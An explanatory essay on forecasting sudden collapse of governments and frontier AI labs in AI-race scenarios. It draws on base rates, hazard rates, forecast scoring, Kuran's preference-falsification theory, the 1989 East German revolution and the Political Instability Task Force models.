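# Forecasting the sudden collapse of states and AI labs in AI competition scenarios

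## What counts as collapse, and how forecasts of it are scored

Forecasts of AI competition describe how governments and companies will race to build more capable artificial intelligence, and many look several years ahead. They vary factors such as the speed of research, the supply of chips and the chance of war, but they usually assume that the American and Chinese governments and the handful of companies present at the start will still be there at the end, in much the same form. That simplification is sometimes harmless, but it must sometimes be a mistake, because governments do fall and companies do fail, often with little warning. Is there any way to know in advance when it is safe?

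As of December 2026, the actors in these scenarios are two states and a few dozen companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has a longer list, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu all released new models in November alone, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Gul argues that China therefore has no single point of failure, since one or two of its companies could stumble badly without taking the country off the frontier. By the same reasoning, losing one of the three American leaders would matter more. New companies can also join. Meituan,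 a food-delivery company, entered the race only in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

### What can happen to a state

A workable definition of collapse is a government, state or company quickly losing its ability to act as before. For states, the word covers three quite different events.

In a leader exit, the person at the top dies or leaves the post, whether or not the system of rule changes. In Egypt in 1981, for example, Hosni Mubarak succeeded the assassinated Anwar Sadat, and the same group went on governing by the same rules. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and sorts their exits into four kinds: regular (an election defeat, a term limit, a retirement), irregular (a coup, a revolt, an assassination), removal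 by another state, and natural death. Exits are common, and half the leaders in the data held office for 729 days or less. A forecaster who keeps the same American president in a scenario that ends in 2030 has made an error, because the constitution ends the current term in January 2029.

In a regime change, a different group takes over and governs by different rules, as in Iran in 1979. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, coded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to regime change, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Researchers who treat every leader's exit as the end of a regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50%, and those who count only democratisation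 overestimate their survival by 100%. Forecasts of a new leader in Beijing by 2030 and of the end of Communist Party rule by 2030 therefore need separate probabilities, and the first will normally be higher.

In a state breakdown, central authority stops working or the country splits. Somalia in 1991 is the usual example. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) gives the coding rules of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group whose data underlie much of the statistical work on the subject. Under these rules, a state has failed when its government can no longer govern at least half of the population and territory it is responsible for. The rules also cover a dissolution that the old elite resists, but not one that the old state carries out under its own laws, such as the split of Czechoslovakia in 1993.

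Numbers taken from such data depend on its coding rules. The task force files breakdowns under a wider heading, "adverse regime change", and its main test for that is a drop of six points or more within three years on an index that runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Marshall and colleagues admit that any such threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", and they review borderline cases, about 15% of those they examine, one by one. A more serious limit for AI forecasting is that abrupt moves toward democracy do not count. If an elected government replaced the Chinese Communist Party within a year, with little violence and no gap in central authority, the change could transform the AI race, but the coders would record no failure under these rules.

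The task force also codes civil wars and mass killings, and statistical modellers try to predict the instability onset, meaning the first year of any such episode. The onset can come well before a government falls. Marshall and colleagues date the Cuban revolution from December 1956, when Fidel Castro landed on the island, but Fulgencio Batista's government lasted until January 1959. Someone who correctly predicted the onset would still not have known whether Batista's government would survive.

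### What can happen to a lab

More events could count as collapse for a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, than for a state, and the boundaries are looser. A board can remove the leader, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Most of the staff can leave, as Inflection AI's did for Microsoft in 2024. Funding can stop, as it did for the self-driving company Argo AI, which closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew. Another company can take over the lab, and TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese trade-press survey from August 2026, describes xAI's merger with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A government can intervene, and the White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release is a mild example. Last, a lab can stop voluntarily. No lab had clearly done so by the summer of 2026, but *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026)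 compared the mood among the leading labs to a motor race under a caution flag, with everyone slowing and no formal agreement to do so.

Several of these events can happen without collapse. Three months after TMTPost described the merger, Gul still listed xAI among America's model-building labs. A forecaster asked in 2025 whether xAI would "survive" to the end of 2026 could therefore defend yes or no. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against events up to 2022. They hold questions to a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer without asking what the words mean. "Will OpenAI release a newly trained model during 2030?" comes much closer to passing than "Will OpenAI collapse by 2030?", which fails.

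### From a yearly chance to a chance over several years

The natural starting point for a probability is a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a set of comparable cases. The forecaster has to choose that set, called the reference class, and the choice can largely determine the estimate. Tetlock and colleagues faced this problem with nuclear weapons. Three of the 21 plausible candidates on their 1988 list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the reference class is instead all of the world's 200 or so states, the rate is 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but the second is lower because it includes unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. For the Chinese government, the reference class could be all states, all autocracies, one-party regimes or great powers, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

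Many base rates come per year, while an AI forecast may cover five or ten years. The link between them is the hazard rate: the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *f* a year and stays the same for *T* years, the chance of at least one event is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of collapse is *f* each year, the chance of getting through one year is (1 − *f*), the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*)^*T*, and the chance of a collapse in that time is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. At 1% a year, with each year independent of the others, the chance over 100 years is 63.4%. They describe two common mistakes, which are adding the yearly figures to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%. Adding is nearly right over short periods (1% a year for five years comes to 4.9%, against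 5% by adding), but averaging is always a bad mistake, and an easy one to make when a collapse seems remote in any given year.

The formula assumes a constant *f*, but real hazards change. A government may be far more fragile during a succession or a lost war than in the years on either side. The chance that it survives the whole period is then the product of its yearly chances of survival. Uncertainty about *f* also affects the forecast. If a forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, the average is 1%, but the chance of collapse over 100 years is about 43%. This is lower than a constant 1% hazard would give, because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is zero and collapse never happens.

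### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The simplest forecasts are yes-or-no warnings that a country is in danger. A warning is a hit if the event follows and a false alarm if it doesn't. An event without a warning is a miss. Precision is the share of warnings that are hits. Each of these figures should come with the lead time, which is how long before the event the forecast was made, because a warning the night before a coup is much less useful than one a year ahead.

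People often summarize forecasting performance with a single percentage. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, reported "over 80% accuracy" at a two-year lead time, for example. For a rare event, that figure is not very informative on its own. Suppose a model covers 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), 20 of which bring a crisis. If it catches 80% of the crises and correctly clears 80% of the calm years, it flags 16 crises and raises 196 false alarms.

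| | Crisis followed | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model was right in 800 of 1,000 cases, so it was 80% accurate. But only 16 of its 212 warnings were correct, a precision of 7.5%. A forecaster who never issued a warning would have been 98% accurate.

The problem is older than political forecasting. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses John Park Finley, a US Army sergeant who published 2,803 tornado predictions in 1884 and got over 96% of them right. Critics soon pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by never predicting a tornado. Only 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, but that is about 15 times as many as random guessing would have produced. Similarly, in the invented model, a crisis follows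 7.5% of warnings and only 0.5% of all-clears. The model sorts dangerous years from safe ones quite well, but a reader who takes a warning to mean that a crisis is probable will still be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Researchers disagree about which single number to use instead. Ebert and Milne favour the Peirce skill score, which is the share of events that the forecaster caught minus the share of non-events that set off a false alarm. Someone who never warns scores zero, Finley scores 0.52 and the invented model scores 0.60. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, cautions that this score gives too much weight to the events caught when events are rare. The invented model's 0.60, for example, sounds much better than its precision of 7.5%, so it is safer to ask for the whole table than to rely on one number.

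Probability forecasts need a different measure, such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Good scores are again easy to get when events are rare. In the invented table, someone who says 0% every time averages 0.020 and someone who says 2% every time averages 0.0196. If the model's warnings are turned into well-judged probabilities (7.5% after a warning, 0.5% otherwise), it averages 0.0188, so a real ability to tell risky countries from safe ones barely improves the score. A Brier score for political upheaval therefore needs a benchmark beside it. Tetlock and colleagues used two: a forecast of "no change" everywhere, and the base rate.

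They also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so zeros were replaced with 1% to keep the scores finite. An AI scenario in which the same states and labs last throughout, if read as a forecast, gives zero probability to any collapse. Its writer can fairly reply that the forecast is conditional on nobody collapsing, but then the reader needs to know how likely that condition is.

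A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise at every other probability. Calibration is useful but easy to overrate, because a forecaster who says 2% for every country in the invented table is perfectly calibrated while giving Somalia and Switzerland the same risk. A model with enough variables can fit almost any past, so an out-of-sample test checks it on cases that its builders did not use. Benchmarks can also benefit from hindsight. Tetlock and colleagues took their base rates from the same years on which they scored the forecasts, and they note that no observer in 1988 or 1997 could have known those rates.

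All of these measures need observed collapses, and very few occur among the actors in an AI race. Tracking 20 governments and labs for five years gives 100 actor-years. If each actor's true hazard of collapse is 3% a year, the expected number of collapses is three, but about a fifth of the time there will be one or none, which is what a forecaster who put the hazard at 1% would have predicted. To get enough events, researchers pool many countries over many decades, but most of those countries look very little like the United States or China.

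## Theories of why revolutions come as a surprise

Because comparable collapses are rare, a forecaster might prefer to start from a theory of how governments fall, and then watch for the conditions that bring one down. The best-known theory of this kind, set out in the economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), implies that some revolutions will surprise everyone, however closely they watch. The French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 shocked even many of the people who wanted them. *Sparks and prairie fires* attributes this to preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one privately wants because of social pressure. If enough people do it, a government that most citizens dislike looks as secure as a popular one, even to the citizens themselves.

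### How a person decides whether to speak out

Kuran's model has a government, an opposition and a large population of people who lead neither side. Each person has a private preference, *x*, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot. It runs from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition). Each person also has a public preference, which in the simplified version is a choice between backing the government and backing the opposition.

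Reputation and integrity both affect that choice. Each camp rewards its supporters, and a larger camp rewards them more because it offers more company and support. People also dislike pretending, and dislike it more the further the pretence is from their real view. Kuran assumes that citizens consider only what will happen to them personally, not whether the revolution would be good for the country, because a single person has almost no effect on the outcome.

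Let *S* be the share of the population that a person expects to back the opposition. The person joins the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F(S) is the reward for siding with the opposition, f(1 − S) is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the value of honesty, which rises as the public position gets closer to the private one. Kuran keeps these functions general, but simple numbers show how they work. Suppose each camp's reward equals its share of the population, and N(x) is just x. The condition is then S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or x > 1 − S. Someone with a private preference of 0.8, a strong but silent opponent, will speak out on expecting more than 20% of the population to do so. That 20% is the person's threshold.

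If the government then eases repression and the reward for loyalty drops by 0.2, the condition becomes x > 0.9 − S, and the same person's threshold falls to 10% with no change of opinion. Kuran thinks something like this happened in France and Iran, where the rulers had eased repression shortly before they fell. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, who thought the most perilous moment for a bad government was "one when it seeks to mend its ways".

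### Two societies that look the same

Before Kuran, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in these terms in his 1978 article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, and their thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had needed two other rioters instead, only the first person would have rioted.

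Kuran used a ten-person version in *Now out of Never* (1991), an article about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The thresholds are percentages of the population. In society A in the table, one person opposes the government whatever happens, so the opposition starts at 10%. Everyone else needs an opposition of at least 20% to join, so it stays at 10%. In society B, the second person's threshold is 10 instead of 20, so that person joins and the opposition grows to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, and so on until only the person with a threshold of 100 still supports the government. Society C is invented and does not come from the article.

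| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Opposition ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| C | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 18 | 10% |

The day before the revolution in society B, an observer would have seen one dissident and nine loyal citizens in each of the three societies. Better information about the general mood would not have helped much, because A and B have almost the same average threshold, and C stays quiet even though its people are by far the most ready to rebel. To forecast correctly, the observer would have needed to know the threshold of one particular person, who had never said anything in public.

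A change in expectations can have the same effect as a change in one person. In one of Kuran's 1989 examples, the country is stable with nobody openly opposing the government, but it would also be stable with everybody opposing it. If an event convinces people that more than 20% of them oppose the government, support for the opposition grows to 100%, and if it convinces them of anything less, support falls back to zero. Kuran defines a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump needed to start it, which here is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In another example, the government also has unanimous public support, but the jump needed is 50% and the shift would stop at 80%, so the potential is only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

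Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gets a similar result from different assumptions. Ten people can each join a revolt, which succeeds if at least three of them do. Each person privately knows how much they would lose by joining, and joins if that loss is less than the chance that their joining decides whether the revolt succeeds. Three patterns of behaviour are then self-consistent: nobody joins and the revolt has no chance of success, each person joins with a probability of 3.6% and it has about a 0.5% chance, or each joins with a probability of 28% and it has about a 57% chance. The three cases differ only in what people expect of one another.

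### Why the outcome looks inevitable afterwards

If Kuran is right, small accidents can bring down a government when revolutionary potential is high. He describes several in Petrograd in February 1917. On the first day, people were queuing because of rumours of a food shortage, a lockout had left 20,000 workers in the streets, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women workers left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The monarchy fell within four days. A few weeks earlier, in a talk in Switzerland, Lenin had predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came.

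Historians tend to explain revolutions by large causes, and Kuran thinks these explanations are partly an illusion. After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had concealed, and there are always enough of them to support almost any explanation. Marxist historians of 1917 point to the many strikes of the preceding decades, but there were far fewer in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. Writers who attribute the Iranian revolution to economic disappointment overlook Turkey, Brazil and India, where the shocks of the 1970s also hurt some groups severely but no revolution followed. Participants add to the problem because, after a revolution, it is prudent for them to claim they had always opposed the old government.

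Descriptions of a country before a revolution usually come from people who knew how it ended, so the warning signs in them will look clearer than they were. This bias affects any reference class of past collapses built from such descriptions.

### East Germany in 1989

In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans revolted against the communist government, which put down the revolt by force. Mass demonstrations then disappeared for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations in the city from 25 September, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, roughly 250 times the size of the gathering nine weeks earlier. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

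Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, examined 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and explains their growth by what people learned from them. Each citizen knew something about how bad the regime was, but learned how much others knew or minded from the size of the crowd. Once this was public, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations slowly died out because people had little left to learn from them. In Kuran's model, people join a growing crowd because it becomes safer and more rewarding, while in Lohmann's they join because the crowd changes their minds about the regime. An outside observer would find the two processes hard to tell apart, and neither gives much warning.

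Watching known dissidents would not have helped forecast the East German revolution of 1989. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) found that no group organised the Leipzig gathering of 9 October, when thousands came and the authorities did not attempt a crackdown. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, reports their conclusion that opposition groups stayed marginal to events. His own impression was that members of these groups were considerably more likely than other people to demonstrate, but he accepts the survey evidence.

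That evidence includes interviews with a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990. People who said they had expected larger crowds were more likely to have protested. Kurzman (2004) notes in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* that surveys of a Dutch union movement and a West German antinuclear movement found the same pattern, which a bandwagon would produce. The Leipzig evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the interviews took place a year after the protesters had won. Lohmann calls the survey's potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling" and asks whether people would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

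### Can anyone measure hidden opinion?

The theory fits almost any outcome, because citizens could have been hiding their views before a government fell or could still be hiding them under one that survives. Without evidence from sources other than the revolution itself, the theory can only explain events afterwards.

Some of that evidence comes from political scientists' simulations of Kuran's model, in which each agent sees the behaviour of only part of the population. Cascades were rare in these simulations but spread through most of the population when they occurred, which matches the historical pattern. How much the agents could see was crucial, and differences in how far the early followers could see mattered considerably more than the influence of the first people to protest. But a simulation can show only that the assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, and real people may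 behave differently. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) lists ease of simulation among the attractions of cascade theories but argues that "important things have been lost" between Granovetter's work and popular accounts of the Arab Spring as a Twitter or Facebook revolution.

Opinion research comes closer to measuring what people privately think. Communist governments did some, but kept it to themselves. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research polled samples of more than 1,000 people in writing and in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to the person who gave it. The Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances". Citizens might have learned from such figures how many others shared their doubts, but hardly any saw them.

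Researchers today use list experiments, which let people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it directly. They split respondents at random into two groups. One reads, for example, three harmless statements, and the other reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, then about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no one can tell which individuals do.

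Estimates of how many people hide their opposition vary by country. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found a much bigger gap. More than 90% of respondents approved of the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put approval at 50% to 70%, and some respondents may have hidden their views even then. The paper also estimates that fear of repression keeps about 40% of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime.

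Preference falsification is real, and in China it seems to be large. But list experiments measure only private preferences, and a country where 40% secretly oppose the government could be A, B or C in the table above. Forecasters also need to know people's thresholds, especially those of the people who would move early.

### What critics think can and cannot be known

Charles Kurzman, a sociologist who interviewed participants in the Iranian revolution, doubts that thresholds exist in advance. A pollster applying Kuran's theory would have to ask people whether they support a protest, how big it would have to be before they joined, and whether they expect it to get that big. Kurzman argues that in Iran the answers changed during the revolution and because of it. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal oppositionist, still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978 but had sided with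 Ayatollah Khomeini by late October. People did not know what they would do because they had never seriously imagined the situation. Kurzman admits that he doesn't know what he would do either, although he specialises in revolutions.

This disagreement affects whether forecasts can improve. If Kuran is right, people's hidden views exist before the crisis, and better methods could uncover some of them. In 1989 he hoped that researchers might soon be able to track a society's revolutionary potential, but he added that announcing a high figure could set off a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. If Kurzman is right, there is nothing definite to uncover until the crisis begins. People probably both hide their views and change them, since the list experiments show the first and the Iranian interviews show the second. On either view, forecasters should not expect to predict the date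 of a revolution.

In a 1995 symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Randall Collins argued that structural theories can predict the breakdown of states on a scale of decades, from slow and visible causes such as military overextension, strained finances and splits in the elite. He had forecast the decline of Soviet power some years before it happened. Charles Tilly, in *To Explain Political Processes*, criticized the search for one general model of revolution and preferred to look for smaller causal mechanisms that recur in different combinations.

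Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, still held that revolutions will go on surprising people, but conceded that forecasters can identify relatively vulnerable countries. These claims are compatible because a forecaster can know that a state is weak without knowing which event will bring it down. The concession brings Kuran fairly close to Collins.

Predictions over decades are too coarse for a forecast about AI. Suppose a structural theorist boldly gives a government even odds of breaking down within 30 years. If the risk is constant, it comes to 2.3% a year, or 11% over a five-year scenario. This is too high to ignore, but the scenario's author would still be right to make survival the main case.

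Lists of vulnerable countries also contain many false alarms. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that the potential for rebellion usually lies dormant but has some predictive power once a critical period begins. A column in The Moscow Times (2011) took up this idea and ranked countries by political freedom, corruption, exposure to food prices and internet use. Libya, Algeria and Egypt made the top ten, but by the time the column appeared, at the end of February 2011, Egypt's president had already fallen and Libya was in revolt. The top ten also included Russia, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Venezuela, where no uprising toppled the government in the next ten years.

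### Staff who watch one another

Much of Kuran's model fits a frontier lab. Employees may keep their doubts about the leadership to themselves, because their pay, shares and friendships depend on staying in good standing. Anyone thinking of resigning in protest will look at who else is going. Kuran gives influential people more weight, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. In a lab, a few senior researchers would have similar influence. A workforce that seems loyal could therefore be ready to leave within days, as OpenAI's nearly was in November 2023, when most of its staff signed a letter threatening to resign.

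A company is also much better connected than a country. People in Leipzig had to go to the square to find out how many others had come, while a company's employees share chat channels and can all read a list of signatures. If, as in the simulations, a cascade depends most on how far the early followers can see, this should make one easier.

Lab employees, however, have much less to fear than the protesters in Leipzig, who risked prison or worse. An employee who speaks out risks losing a job and some shares, and rival labs are hiring. Dissatisfied staff can leave one at a time without waiting for others, so a lab may lose its best people gradually, without a sudden collapse. They can also talk to journalists or explain in public why they left. Outsiders should therefore have better evidence about the mood inside a lab than they had about East Germany.

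In Kuran's model, power shifts with public support, but a company's board and owners hold legal power whatever the staff think. They can remove a popular leader or keep an unpopular one. A lab can also run out of money even if its employees are sincerely loyal. The threshold arithmetic might apply to a lab's next funding round, because investors watch one another too, but an investor who waits to see what the others do is not necessarily hiding an opinion.

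## Statistical models of political instability

Kuran thought that forecasters could at least identify vulnerable countries. The US government has paid researchers to try since 1994, when Vice President Al Gore asked for a State Failure Task Force. The group, made up of academics consulting for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, gathered data on crises since the 1950s and looked for what the affected countries had in common beforehand.

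King (2005) noted in *State Failure*, a blog post written after Hurricane Katrina, that the task force's charter forbids it from making forecasts for the United States. He thought New Orleans, where a third of the police were not showing up for work, met the task force's definition of a failed state, and he doubted any model could have forecast its failure.

### The first forecasts were too high

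The task force's first model used three variables: a country's level of democracy, its openness to trade, and its infant mortality, a rough measure of living conditions. To save work, the researchers collected data on every state failure but only on a random sample of calm country-years, a "case-control" design that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. This design is good for finding risk factors, but crises make up a much larger share of the sample than of all country-years, so the model's probabilities need correcting.

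If a sample has three calm cases for every crisis, the odds of a crisis in the sample are 1 to 3. If crises really occur in 1.9% of country-years, the true odds are about 1 to 52. A model fitted to the sample will therefore overstate every country's odds by a factor of about 17, and a predicted 50% chance of crisis should be between 5% and 6%.

According to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation of the task force's work, the task force had left out this correction. With it, the same model gave Brazil a probability of 11% instead of the reported 72%, and Somalia 4% instead of 45%. In both cases the odds shrink by a factor of about 20. The correction does not change the ranking, but a government would prepare very differently for a 72% risk than for an 11% one. King and Zeng also concluded that the task force had exaggerated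 its forecasting performance, but they called its data the best in existence and got better forecasts from them with other statistical methods, including neural networks.

### The Goldstone model

The task force's best-known model, which Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, applies the same design more carefully. They identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. Of these, 44 were adverse regime changes, 25 were civil wars, one was a mass killing, and the other 71 combined several kinds of crisis. The researchers counted crises in the same country as one episode if they were less than five years apart.

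The researchers could use 117 of the episodes, because the others began too early or in countries too new to have data from two years before. For each episode, they randomly drew three controls from countries in the same region that had been stable for several years before and after. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in the same year. Without this matching, the model might have reflected little more than the fact that African countries had more crises than European ones. They drew three sets of controls this way and kept only variables that helped predict instability in all three samples.

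They tested many variables, and four were enough:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality, relative to the world average that year
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

Regime type was the most powerful predictor. It depends on how openly a country chooses its leader and how freely people can take part in politics. The last column of the table compares each regime type's odds of instability two years later with those of a full autocracy, other things being equal.

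| Regime type | Description | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for the top job, and little or no political participation (North Korea, Saudi Arabia) | 1 |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections with open participation (Costa Rica, Mongolia) | 2.7 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but flawed or with limited participation | 6.2 |
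| Partial autocracy | Either competitive elections or real participation, but not both (Singapore, Jordan) | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Competitive elections between polarized, uncompromising blocs (Thailand before the 2006 coup) | 36.9 |

The model puts China and the United States in its two safest categories, full autocracy and full democracy, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant. Odds can sound more dramatic than probabilities. If a full autocracy had a 0.3% chance of an onset of instability, an otherwise identical factional partial democracy would have about a 10% chance.

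The variables' effects on the odds of instability multiply. State discrimination nearly doubles the odds, so a factional partial democracy that also discriminates has about 71 times the odds of a full autocracy that doesn't. Having four or more neighbours in conflict multiplies the odds by 22, but only 11 of the onsets happened in such countries, and the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 142.

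The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism includes low-level violence, such as intimidating voters, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type barely changed. This result answers much of the objection, but coders also need to classify a regime without knowing what happened next.

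Income inequality, ethnic diversity, inflation and dependence on oil added nothing useful to the model, and neural networks did not predict substantially better. A rival model by James Fearon and David Laitin, which included income, population and mountainous terrain, classified about 71% of the cases correctly, against about 82% for the four-variable model. The four-variable model's accuracy changed little with lead time. It was slightly higher one year ahead and still about 75% four years ahead. This suggests that the model detects long-lasting weakness but gives little indication of when a crisis will start.

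### What the 1995–2004 test showed

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model by making the forecasts an analyst could have made in 1994. They estimated the weights from data up to that year, ranked all eligible countries by risk based on their condition in 1993, and checked which ones became unstable in 1995. They then moved forward a year at a time to 2004, updating the weights each time. The table below counts the top fifth of each ranking as a warning.

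| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets, while a random fifth of the list would have included about four. But 233 of its 251 warnings were false alarms, so its precision was about 7%. That is about four times the base rate of 1.7% and about 24 times the 0.3% rate among countries without a warning.

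The top tenth did better, with 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%. The paper also reports that instability followed 87% of the country-years in the riskiest tenth, but that figure comes from the matched samples, in which a quarter of all cases were crises by design. Quoting it as the chance that a high-risk country will collapse would repeat the mistake in the first task force forecasts.

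The test was also easier than it looks. The weights came only from earlier years, but the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets (Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004) were not in that data. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

The bigger limit is that the coding rules leave out peaceful transitions to democracy, including several of those from communism in Eastern Europe. East Germany is not among the 141 episodes. The model would probably have rated a government like East Germany's low-risk because it was a full autocracy, and that forecast would have been scored as correct even though the government fell. The model also makes no forecasts for countries already in an episode. The data code Afghanistan as in an episode from 1978, so the fall of the Taliban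 government in 2001 was not a new onset.

### Why the model got worse

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same years the original paper used to test the model, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings probably explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as low-risk.

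The original researchers may have fitted their model too closely to the past, since they tried many variables and some would have looked useful by chance. Overfitting would explain a decline after 2004, but not why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, which they had also used to choose the variables. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Luck probably also contributed, since the test window had only 21 onsets.

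They found similar problems in Håvard Hegre and colleagues' forecasts of armed conflict and in Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder's forecasts of nonviolent uprisings. Chenoweth and Ulfelder's work, published in 2017, matters most here because it covers the kind of event that the Goldstone model leaves out. They compared several theories of why uprisings start, including theories based on grievances, modernization and political opportunity, and used the strongest indicators to predict uprisings in 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed, as we would expect from Kuran's theory, because none of these indicators measures people's thresholds.

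The Goldstone model also relies on data on state discrimination that nobody has updated since 2009. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), Baillie, Howe and colleagues therefore built a simpler replacement from public data that is still updated. Their data cover 176 countries and include 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017, a base rate of 2.0%. They started with the best single variable and added others until the forecasts stopped improving significantly, ending with three: regime type, infant mortality and years since the last crisis.

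The researchers scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of events that the model catches. Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more events but usually produces more false alarms, and the score is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.02 here. The one-year model scored 0.108 in tests on 1975–1999 and 0.078 on 2000–2015, which the researchers had held out. The held-out score is about four times that of guessing but still far below the perfect score of 1. The two-year model scored 0.084, but its task was easier because a crisis is about twice as likely within two years as within one.

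Baillie and colleagues regard the drop after 2000 as normal variation because the new scores were within the range they had expected. They also report that both models tended to predict too many crises among the riskiest countries, perhaps because instability had become less common. A more complicated method, which used an average of 11 variables, scored only 0.038 for one year ahead.

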